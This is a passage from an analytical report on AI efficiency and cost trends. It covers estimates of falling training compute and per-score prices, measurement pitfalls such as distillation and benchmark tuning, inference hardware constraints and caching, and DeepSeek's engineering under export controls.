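Some of this difference may arise because the record for the least training compute falls as more developers release models, even if typical methods stay the same. Efficiency varies widely even among models from the same developer. After accounting for release period, Mertens and colleagues found that those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. MIRI's lines also run through record-setting models, so they have the same bias.

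Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews earlier estimates, and its best guess is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate includes gains from the later stages of training, which most studies capture poorly. As a rough check, it compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's much newer gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute but scores far higher on MMLU. That comparison suggests only 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range, 2-fold to 6-fold, but takes it from a 2024 study.

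| Estimate | Models from | Quantity measured | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Compute for a given loss | 3× (1.4–130×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | Compute for a given ability, from frontier models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Improvements shared by all developers | 3.5× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a fixed low score | 6× (major developers), 60× (all) |
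| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a fixed score | 16× (median), 60× (weighted average) |
| Epoch AI | – | Best guess, all stages of training | 10× (2–50×) |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. This is partly because they measure different things, as the table shows. A catch-up rate is needed to estimate how soon a small company could train last year's best model, but using it to forecast next year's best model would probably exaggerate the contribution of better methods.

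### What else looks like efficiency

Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so researchers have to estimate it, and their errors can be large. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, partly because they estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations to train, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27, several times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Based on Epoch AI's figures for how many chips OpenAI used and for how many days, GPT-4.5 would have taken between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, which is only about 150 to 700 times as many as Llama 2 70B.

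With the smaller growth in compute and the return to compute that Mertens and colleagues estimate, compute contributes a quarter to two-fifths less to the improvement at the frontier. It still contributes at least two and a half times as much as shared improvements in methods, so their main conclusion probably holds. They also found that GPT-4.5 performed unusually poorly for its compute compared with other OpenAI models, as one would expect if they had overestimated that compute.

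An error in compute estimates does not affect the estimated rate of progress if it is the same for all models, but it does if it grows over time. If the newest models took only a third of the compute that outsiders assume, methods have improved three times as much as the estimates suggest. Anthropic has said that public estimates for its models are typically too high, which would be an error in this direction. Leaving out reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because as developers use more compute in the later stages of training, counting only pretraining compute makes their newer models look more efficient than they are.

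Better training text reduces the compute a model needs, but the developer may have paid heavily for the text. These studies count the saving in compute but not the spending on data. Epoch AI points out that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Epoch AI also doubts that changes in model design could explain all the measured progress. Progress of tenfold a year would imply a gain of nearly a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs are not very different.

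Better text and better use of text are also hard to separate. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates that the two together raise the rate of progress in small models from about 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, so part of the later gain came from using more text and repeating it less. Gundlach attributes perhaps a 2-fold to 4-fold saving over the whole period to the quality of the text.

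Distillation can make the saving look even larger, since the teacher's compute usually goes uncounted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold saving only for someone who already has the teacher. Distillation may also explain an odd result in the MMLU-Pro data. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek, despite its reputation for efficiency, used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft is known for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on synthetic text, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to produce such text. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, but developers often don't say which models they distilled.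 Including the known ones changed the rate only from sixfold to fivefold.

Developers can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that at least one major developer had used to advertise a model with benchmarks that none had. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 higher on the advertised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But with k at 0.168, a 0.12 increase in ability is equivalent to doubling training compute. If tuning had added that much within a single year, a measured sixfold gain in efficiency would really be threefold.

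These studies count only training compute, so they leave out the extra cost of using reasoning models. MIRI's analysis compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and took about an eleventh of the training compute. But it generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices MIRI considers most representative, running the tests on the newer model cost about $38, roughly 11 times as much as the $3.40 for the older one.

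## The price of a fixed level of ability

Customers don't necessarily pay less when training compute falls, as the two Qwen models illustrate. Published prices are a more direct measure of what an ability costs to use. But a price also includes the seller's profit or loss, so it can fall faster or more slowly than the cost of running the model.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score with the models on sale at each date since 2023. They counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token. The five benchmarks, listed in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, are practice papers for AIME, an American mathematics competition; FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems; GPQA Diamond, a science test; chess puzzles;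 and a collection called Mystery Game Puzzles.

On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics benchmarks and 7- to 10-fold on the games.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. The 75% is corrected for guessing and corresponds to 81.25% correct answers. They date o3 to January 31, the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, so the example may concern that model instead. The fall in this example is also unusually steep, since at the average rate the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

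No other technology in the report's comparison became cheaper nearly as fast.

| Technology | Period | Yearly fall in price | Years needed to fall as far as AI does in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13× | 1 |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84× | 4 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51× | 6 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16× | 18 |
| Electricity for US homes | 1892–1973 | 1.05× | 54 |

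The comparison somewhat favors AI because it sets three years of a young technology against decades of older ones, including the years after their fastest progress. Epoch AI's chart goes back five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the part before 2023 is an extrapolation. Models with the same benchmark score can also differ greatly, whereas a unit of electricity changes little over the decades. Developers may have trained newer models specifically for the tests. The 13-fold rate applies only to customers who always switch to the cheapest model, and few do.

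The price of a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first achieves it. The decline starts at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) and slows to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) after two years. If it slows steadily in between, a result that initially costs $1 costs about 14 cents after six months, 3 cents after a year, and well under half a cent after two years. These figures are averages across the five benchmarks, only three of which show the pattern clearly.

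### Hardware, competition and better methods

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes of the fall. They took historical prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on Epoch AI's benchmark runs. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

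log(cost of running the benchmark) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

where t is time and logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score). The coefficient β2 measures how quickly the cost changes at a constant score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

On this measure, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME. They fell 4.7-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, so its 90% range is wide, from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

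To estimate the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to these models, so the price should stay close to the cost of running them. Costs for open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. They attribute the difference between this rate and the overall rate to shrinking profit margins, and divide the open-weight rate by the yearly improvement in hardware to get the contribution of better methods.

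| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better methods | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3× | 11.7× |

"Better methods" covers everything left after the other two, including better training data, distillation, mixture of experts, over-training and improvements in how providers run models on their chips.

The estimate of competition's effect is the least certain. The 90% ranges for open-weight models and for all models overlap widely on both benchmarks, so the data are compatible with competition having no effect. The threefold gain from methods also depends on selecting the best models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such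 as speed.

Prices fell faster for higher scores, as in Emberson and Roodman's report. The cost of reaching the highest group of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. An earlier Epoch AI study found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower rates partly to counting the tokens used, since a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer.

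### Why list prices fell much more slowly

A price index for the whole market shows a much slower price decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores, which place models on a single capability scale. A regression estimated the monthly change in price per token at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scale give central estimates between 29% and 59%.

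| Study | Quantity measured | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, including tokens used | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a score with the best models for the money | 5–12× |
| Zhu | Average list price per token at constant capability | 1.7× |
| Zhu | Lowest list price per token among fairly capable models | 1.6–2.3× |

Part of the gap comes from averaging. Sellers rarely change a model's price, and Zhu found that existing prices fell only about 7% a year. An old model can therefore stay on sale at its old price after a better one makes it a poor choice. It still counts in Zhu's average, which weights every listing equally, but it doesn't affect the lowest price for reaching a given score.

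Averaging can't explain the last row of the table, because that row also follows the cheapest models. The level of ability probably matters. Zhu's two thresholds are the median and the 75th percentile of the models on sale in January 2025, well short of the best available, and the price fell faster above the higher threshold. Gundlach and colleagues' slow rate for low scores fits this pattern. Zhu's prices are also per token, so they exclude any saving from a model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer.

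Zhu also tried to measure prices per completed task, but had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026. The results were too uncertain to show whether prices rose or fell. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest costs, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold figure.

The index suggests that price studies are sensitive to contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on Zhu's scale showed signs of it. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the estimated price decline to 29–32% a year, because it changed the distances between models on the scale. Contamination would also affect the other two studies, which follow fixed scores instead of a scale, because a cheap model that has seen the questions can reach a high score.

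### The premium on a new ability

The first company to offer a new ability can charge much more than it costs to run the model, because customers can't get the same thing elsewhere. Once rivals catch up, competition can push the price close to that cost. Emberson and Roodman suggest this scarcity premium as a reason prices fall fastest at first, though they didn't test that explanation.

Suppose the cost of serving a given level of ability falls 4.7-fold a year, and the first seller charges five times its cost. If competition removes the whole markup within a year, the price falls about 23-fold in the first year and 4.7-fold in each later year, even though the cost falls at the same rate throughout. The real figures somewhat resemble this pattern. After two years, prices in Emberson and Roodman's data fall 4.7-fold a year, almost exactly the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight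 models, whose sellers should have little markup to lose.

The match is suggestive, but the two studies cover different benchmarks and periods. The slowdown may also occur because the easiest technical savings come first. A developer that has just reached a new ability with a large, slow model can soon distil that model into a small one, and later savings are harder to find. Both causes probably contribute, but prices alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

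In Zhu's data, half of the total fall in price came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models entered the market. Existing models contributed almost nothing to the fall in those months. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for about a third of the February fall, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini for about two-thirds of the September one. Much of the September undercutting therefore came from OpenAI, which sold these small models alongside its large one. Small models cost less to run, so some of that fall came from lower costs as well as lower margins.

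A markup over cost can disappear only once, so its loss can explain only a limited share of a long fall in price. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years. If the price started at ten times the cost and ended equal to the cost, the cost still fell about 220-fold, or about sixfold a year.

The same reasoning applies to subsidies. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, objects that investors are paying for part of the fall in prices, because AI companies lose money. The subsidy would exaggerate the fall in costs only to the extent that it has grown. If a company used to charge exactly what a model cost to run and now charges half, the subsidy accounts for a factor of two in the fall in price, however long the period.

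Open-weight models can reduce the premium even when no rival sells anything better. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the best models overall on several general measures. A customer who already had such a card could get last year's best scores for little more than the cost of the electricity. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models were the cheapest way to get most low and middling scores on GPQA Diamond in November 2025, but closed models usually set the highest scores.

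The leader thus has perhaps a year to earn back what it spent on a new ability, and most of the premium may be gone after six months. Meanwhile, the cost of training the leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Epoch AI concludes that a company can't easily hold its position with a fixed level of ability and has to keep developing better models or compete on other services. Falling prices therefore give the leader a reason to invest in the next model if it expects customers to pay a new premium for it.

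### The summer of 2026

According to figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September (Fortune, 2026).

Part of that drop probably came from customers switching to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Zhu's index, which holds capability constant, shows no fall in list prices between January and July, so discounts, price cuts after July and the switch to cheaper models must explain most of the difference. A customer who replaces an expensive model with an adequate cheap one saves money even if neither model's price has fallen.

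The most capable models stayed expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of storing text for reuse by 75% with Claude Fable 5.1. Running Artificial Analysis's tests still cost $3.69 per task with the new model, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because its reasoning and answers cost more. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the resulting index. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and cost about $1 per task, based on the ratios in the article, so a customer who needed the extra five points paid about 3.5 times as much per task.

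### What the best result costs

The best available result has become more expensive to achieve, even though any given result gets cheaper over time. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the highest-scoring model at each date and found that the cost of running it on their three benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. These models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles.

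Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more on each answer. Among the models that offered the best value, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when cost was held constant as when it was allowed to vary. The difference was smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved the models' mathematics and coding without making each answer more expensive.

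In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, Toby Ord extends his earlier concern about the cost of reasoning to agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. He starts from METR's measure of the longest tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. Ord divides the cost of the model's attempt by this length to get an hourly rate to compare with a human engineer's, which he puts at $120.

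The rates came from a METR chart that shows how much more agents achieve as spending on them rises. At their most economical points, Grok 4 cost about 40 cents an hour and o3 about $40. Every model became more expensive near the limit of its ability. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and o3 to $350 on tasks of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones, so an attempt at the longer task cost roughly 25 times as much ($240 against $10), though the task was less than three times as long.

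These figures understate the cost of using the agents, because half of the attempts fail. If a customer could recognise every failure and try again, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a completed two-hour task would cost about $480 with GPT-5, compared with $240 for a person.

Ord also found that models capable of longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, and took this as moderate evidence that costs are rising over time. The evidence is weaker than that, because the chart includes only a handful of models and he didn't plot their costs against their release dates. METR's prices for OpenAI's models may also have been too high. The finding that a model costs much more per hour near its limit than on easier work is more secure, since it holds for each model separately.

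Epoch AI responded to Ord's argument about reasoning by arguing that such costs fall quickly, and the same response applies to agents. If costs fell 13-fold a year, GPT-5's rate on two-hour tasks would drop from $120 to $13 an hour in about ten months, or in about 17 months if they fell fivefold a year. Ord accepts that customers may only have to wait for a new ability to become affordable, but he expects the wait to get longer.

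Benchmarks leave out some costs that fall more slowly than the price of AI. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, signing as Mira, argues that companies also have to pay for retries, software around the model, and people to check its work. Suppose an agent's work costs $10 and an engineer on $120 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it. If the agent becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $40 to about $31, less than a quarter. Further price cuts would then save little unless the agent also became reliable enough to need less checking.

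### How both trends can continue

Suppose the cost of any existing level of ability falls tenfold a year, and each year's new best level initially costs three times as much as the previous one did. Both rates are within the ranges Gundlach and colleagues found. The cost per task is then as follows.

| Level of ability | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in year 1 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
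| Best in year 2 | – | $3 | $0.30 |
| Best in year 3 | – | – | $9 |

By year 3, a customer who is satisfied with year 1's level of ability pays a hundredth as much as in year 1, while one who always buys the best pays nine times as much. Neither trend limits the other, because they describe different purchases.

The delay before cheap models catch up depends on the factor g by which the initial cost of the best result rises each year and the factor f by which the cost of an existing result falls. If g is 3 and f is 10, a customer who will pay at most $1 per task and can use the best model immediately in year 1 has to wait for later ones. The level first reached in year 2 has to become three times cheaper, which takes about six months, and the level first reached in year 3 has to become nine times cheaper, which takes nearly a year. The delay grows by ln g / ln f years every year, or about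 0.48 years in this example.

The growing delay that Ord describes is therefore compatible with the falling costs that Epoch AI reports. Customers on a fixed budget keep getting better AI, but levels of ability that first appear a year apart become affordable to them about a year and a half apart. If the initial cost instead grew 18-fold a year, the highest rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, those levels would become affordable about two and a quarter years apart.

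The actual delay varies widely between tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing 10 cents to run on AIME scored about as well as $1 models had three months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, the best scores available on a small budget had nearly stopped improving by late 2025. Emberson and Roodman found that prices fall more slowly as an ability gets older, so a customer who needs a very large price reduction may also wait longer than the formula implies.

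## Engineering measurements and cases of scarce compute

Prices have fallen partly because providers run finished models more efficiently. Engineers can measure these gains directly by changing one thing and counting how many tokens the same chips produce. Their measurements also help test the popular explanation that developers find efficiency gains because they are short of chips.

### What limits a chip that serves a model

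A chip serves a request in two phases. It processes the prompt in prefill and writes the answer in decode. According to an Epoch AI study of how quickly models respond to long prompts, a chip can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, so its arithmetic speed can limit how fast prefill runs. In decode, it has to write the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before.

To generate each token, the chip has to read from memory all the parameters that the token uses. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each runs on an H100, which reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds, while the 140 billion operations take only about 0.07 milliseconds. A single user would get at most 48 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. calwoo's *Memory-Bound Inference* puts the H100's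 balance point, where reading and arithmetic take equal time, at 591 operations per byte. Each byte here is used in two operations per token, so the chip has to work on about 300 requests at once before arithmetic becomes the limit.

Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, it generates tokens up to 1.9 times as fast with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even though it can't do arithmetic any faster.

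The memory also has to hold a record of each conversation. A transformer processes each token using lists of numbers, called keys and values, from the earlier tokens. The chip stores these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that the cache for Llama 3.1 405B takes up 516 kilobytes per token. A session of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 52 gigabytes, most of the 80 on an H100. Long sessions thus limit how many requests a chip can work on at once.

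A model too large for one chip runs on several, which have to exchange results for every token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this exchange limits DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user over an ordinary data-centre network at 50 gigabytes a second. The links inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks are 18 times as fast and would raise the limit to about 1,200. Both limits are theoretical best cases.

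### Batching and stored context

Providers batch many users' requests together so that each reading of the parameters produces more output. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports an industry test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from five to 1,536 increased total output from 804 tokens a second to 48,929, or 61 times as many. But each user's speed fell from 161 tokens a second to 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token, compared with 0.2 seconds before.

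The provider can thus sell slow tokens cheaply or fast ones at a high price from the same hardware, so a record for total output is a poor guide to the cost of a usable service. Nexithon Technologies recommends counting only the requests that meet set limits on waiting time, a measure known as goodput. Prefill and decode interfere with each other, because a long prompt can delay other users' answers. TaiChi, a system that adjusts how much the two phases share chips, handled up to 40% more requests within its waiting-time limits than the usual arrangements.

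Storing context is especially useful for agents, because an agent resends its growing conversation to the model at every step. The companies WEKA and Nebius replayed real coding sessions, 512 at a time, on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. When the server could keep caches only in the chips' own memory, it had to discard many caches, and 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier calculations. Adding shared storage on solid-state drives raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. WEKA sells storage systems, so it had an interest in the result, but each test ran for eight hours on a realistic workload.

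Prices reflect the saving too. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic charges $0.50 per million tokens of stored context and $6.25 per million tokens of new text that it stores. In an example from Epoch AI, a request with 100,000 stored tokens, 1,000 new ones and 1,000 tokens of output costs about 8 cents. If Anthropic charged for the whole context as new text, it would cost about 66 cents.

### Smaller caches, numbers and experts

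Developers can also design models to need less memory. In many models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, instead stores a compressed summary from which the model computes the keys and values for every head. The table below shows Zhao and colleagues' figures for three models, with the last column calculated from them.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Training operations per token | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
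|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB | 52 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB | 7 GB |

Storing numbers in fewer bits also saves memory. According to Wing VC, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes at 16 bits, too much for a server with eight H100s, which hold 640 gigabytes in total. At 8 bits it would fit. Using fewer bits increases rounding error, however. DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3, and kept the loss of accuracy below 0.25%. Its next generation stores most of its parameters in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that current chips do 4-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit arithmetic, so for now the change saves only memory.

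Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during decode. A small module predicts the next token or two, and the full model checks the predictions in a single pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. DeepSeek-V3's module predicts one extra token correctly 80 to 90% of the time, so the model generates text about 1.8 times as fast. The gain shrinks when large batches already keep the arithmetic units busy, because checking wrong predictions then uses capacity that other users need.

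A mixture-of-experts model reduces arithmetic by using only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B. Its memory needs don't fall as much, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters and, when serving many users at once, read most of them. Each expert layer sends every token to 8 of 256 specialised experts, plus one shared by all tokens. If the specialised experts were chosen at random, a batch of 100 tokens from different users would use about 96% of them, and each would process only about three tokens. To keep the arithmetic units busy, a provider needs thousands of tokens in each batch and many well-connected chips, so the design suits companies with a lot of users.

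Software updates can speed up chips that a provider already owns. Nvidia says that updates made its GB200 chips up to five times as fast within four months on work that requires quick responses, though this is a seller's best-case figure. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that training speed on unchanged hardware improved by about 20% for AMD's chips and 20 to 85% for Nvidia's. Such gains come mostly while a chip is new and its software is immature.

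### Epoch AI's inference index

Chip makers advertise peak operations per second, which is a poor guide to serving performance if memory and the links between chips are the real limits. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI proposed an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index estimates how many requests from agents a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, it assumes that each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

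On this index, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, so an H200 counts as about three H100s, even though the two are equally fast at arithmetic. Memory could explain that difference. If a model's parameters took up 50 gigabytes on every chip, an 80-gigabyte H100 would have 30 gigabytes left for caches, and a 141-gigabyte H200 would have 91. Links between chips also affect capacity. The index gives a GB300 in a group of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same processor.

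In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then applied the index to estimates of all the AI chips sold. Li found that the world's capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak compute.

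Each unit of peak compute thus became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. A study that measures hardware progress only by operations per dollar would attribute this gain to better methods. In the price data of Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, better methods cut the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score 3.2-fold per year. Dividing that by 1.8 would leave only a 1.8-fold yearly reduction due to methods. The right correction is probably much smaller for short exam questions, because they need little cache, but it could be large for agents.

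The index estimates what the hardware could do, but when Epoch AI checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. The advantage of new chips also depends on the workload. NVIDIA reports that GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200s, in a test with contexts averaging 27,000 tokens and a strict speed target. If models need smaller caches, extra memory becomes less valuable, so savings from hardware and from model design partly overlap. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next step, from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, raises capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold.

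### Does scarcity cause innovation?

Economists have long argued that shortages lead to savings. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that a rise in an input's relative price prompts inventions that use less of it, an effect now called induced innovation. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to lower its total costs and has no reason to prefer saving labour to saving anything else. Later economists answered him by modelling research as a choice between directions. If two equally difficult projects would each save 1% of a different input, a firm would choose the project that saves the input on which it spends more.

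Scarcity can also discourage innovation. Daron Acemoglu showed in 2010 that a shortage of workers encourages new technology if the technology reduces the value of an additional worker, and discourages it if the technology raises that value. A shortage of compute can likewise have either effect. For example, a method that doubles efficiency is worth more to a company with many chips, because it doubles the output of all of them.

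The value functions from earlier in this report make the condition exact. Suppose export controls limit a developer to C operations, so its effective compute is K × C, where K is its efficiency. A 1% gain in K is then worth as much as 1% more compute. If value, V, is a power of effective compute with exponent γ, that gain is worth 1% of γ × V, which falls as C falls. The following table shows the effect of cutting a developer's compute by 90%.

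| Value to the developer | Change in the worth of a 1% efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Linear in loss (b = 0.15) | 41% higher |
| Logarithm of effective compute | none |
| Power of effective compute, γ = 0.2 | 37% lower |
| Power of effective compute, γ = 0.5 | 68% lower |

The shortage strengthens the motive to save only in the linear case. In that same case, efficiency gains lead an unrestricted developer to spend less, so anyone who argues both that scarcity spurs invention and that efficiency raises spending needs different reasons for the two claims. Research also uses compute, so a developer with a tenth of the chips can run fewer experiments, however strong its motive to save.

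A shortage can still change which savings a developer looks for. If slow links between chips hold up a training run, work on those links produces savings sooner than it would for a developer with faster ones. DeepSeek's engineers describe this kind of choice in detail.

### DeepSeek's designs

American export rules kept Nvidia from selling the H100 in China, so the company offered the H800, which has slower links between chips. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek say that the links within a server ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. They trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips. During training, they gave different chips different layers, because splitting individual layers across chips would have required constant communication. They also scheduled the work so that the chips calculated while data was in transit.

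DeepSeek's engineers also changed the model. They placed its 256 experts in groups of 32, one group per server, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. If several of a token's experts were on the same server, the token crossed the slower network between servers only once, and the faster links inside the server distributed it to those experts. This rule would also have been useful with unrestricted H100s, although the engineers present it as a design for the H800. Links inside an H800 server are about four times as fast as those between servers, and with H100s they would be about nine times as fast. The decision not to split layers is better evidence that the restriction shaped DeepSeek's choices.

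Export policy may also have limited the size of the cluster. DeepSeek had designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000, a shortfall that Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

DeepSeek later reduced its models' memory use. *DeepSeek-V4* describes layers that merge the cached entries of several tokens into one and use only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry but use all the entries. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache, although it uses more parameters per token. The title of a later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), refers to further cache compression. Anyone who serves long contexts would want these savings, so they are weaker evidence for the effect of scarcity than DeepSeek's choices about links.

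### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek became famous for the published cost of training its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts that cost at $5.576 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 to extend the context length and 5,000 for post-training. The report states that the cost excludes earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data.

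On 2,048 chips, the training would have taken 57 days. Running the same cluster for a full year would cost about $36 million at the same rental rate, excluding salaries and any other chips. The published figure can therefore be compared with the cost of another model's final training run, but not with a company's research budget.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes such a comparison. Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and Llama performed about as well as V3 or worse. The two companies trained on almost the same amount of text, and V3 needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token, so mixture of experts accounts for nearly all of the difference. DeepSeek made this design work unusually well, but it didn't need a new principle to use less compute than Meta, since Google had built mixture-of-experts language models years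 earlier.

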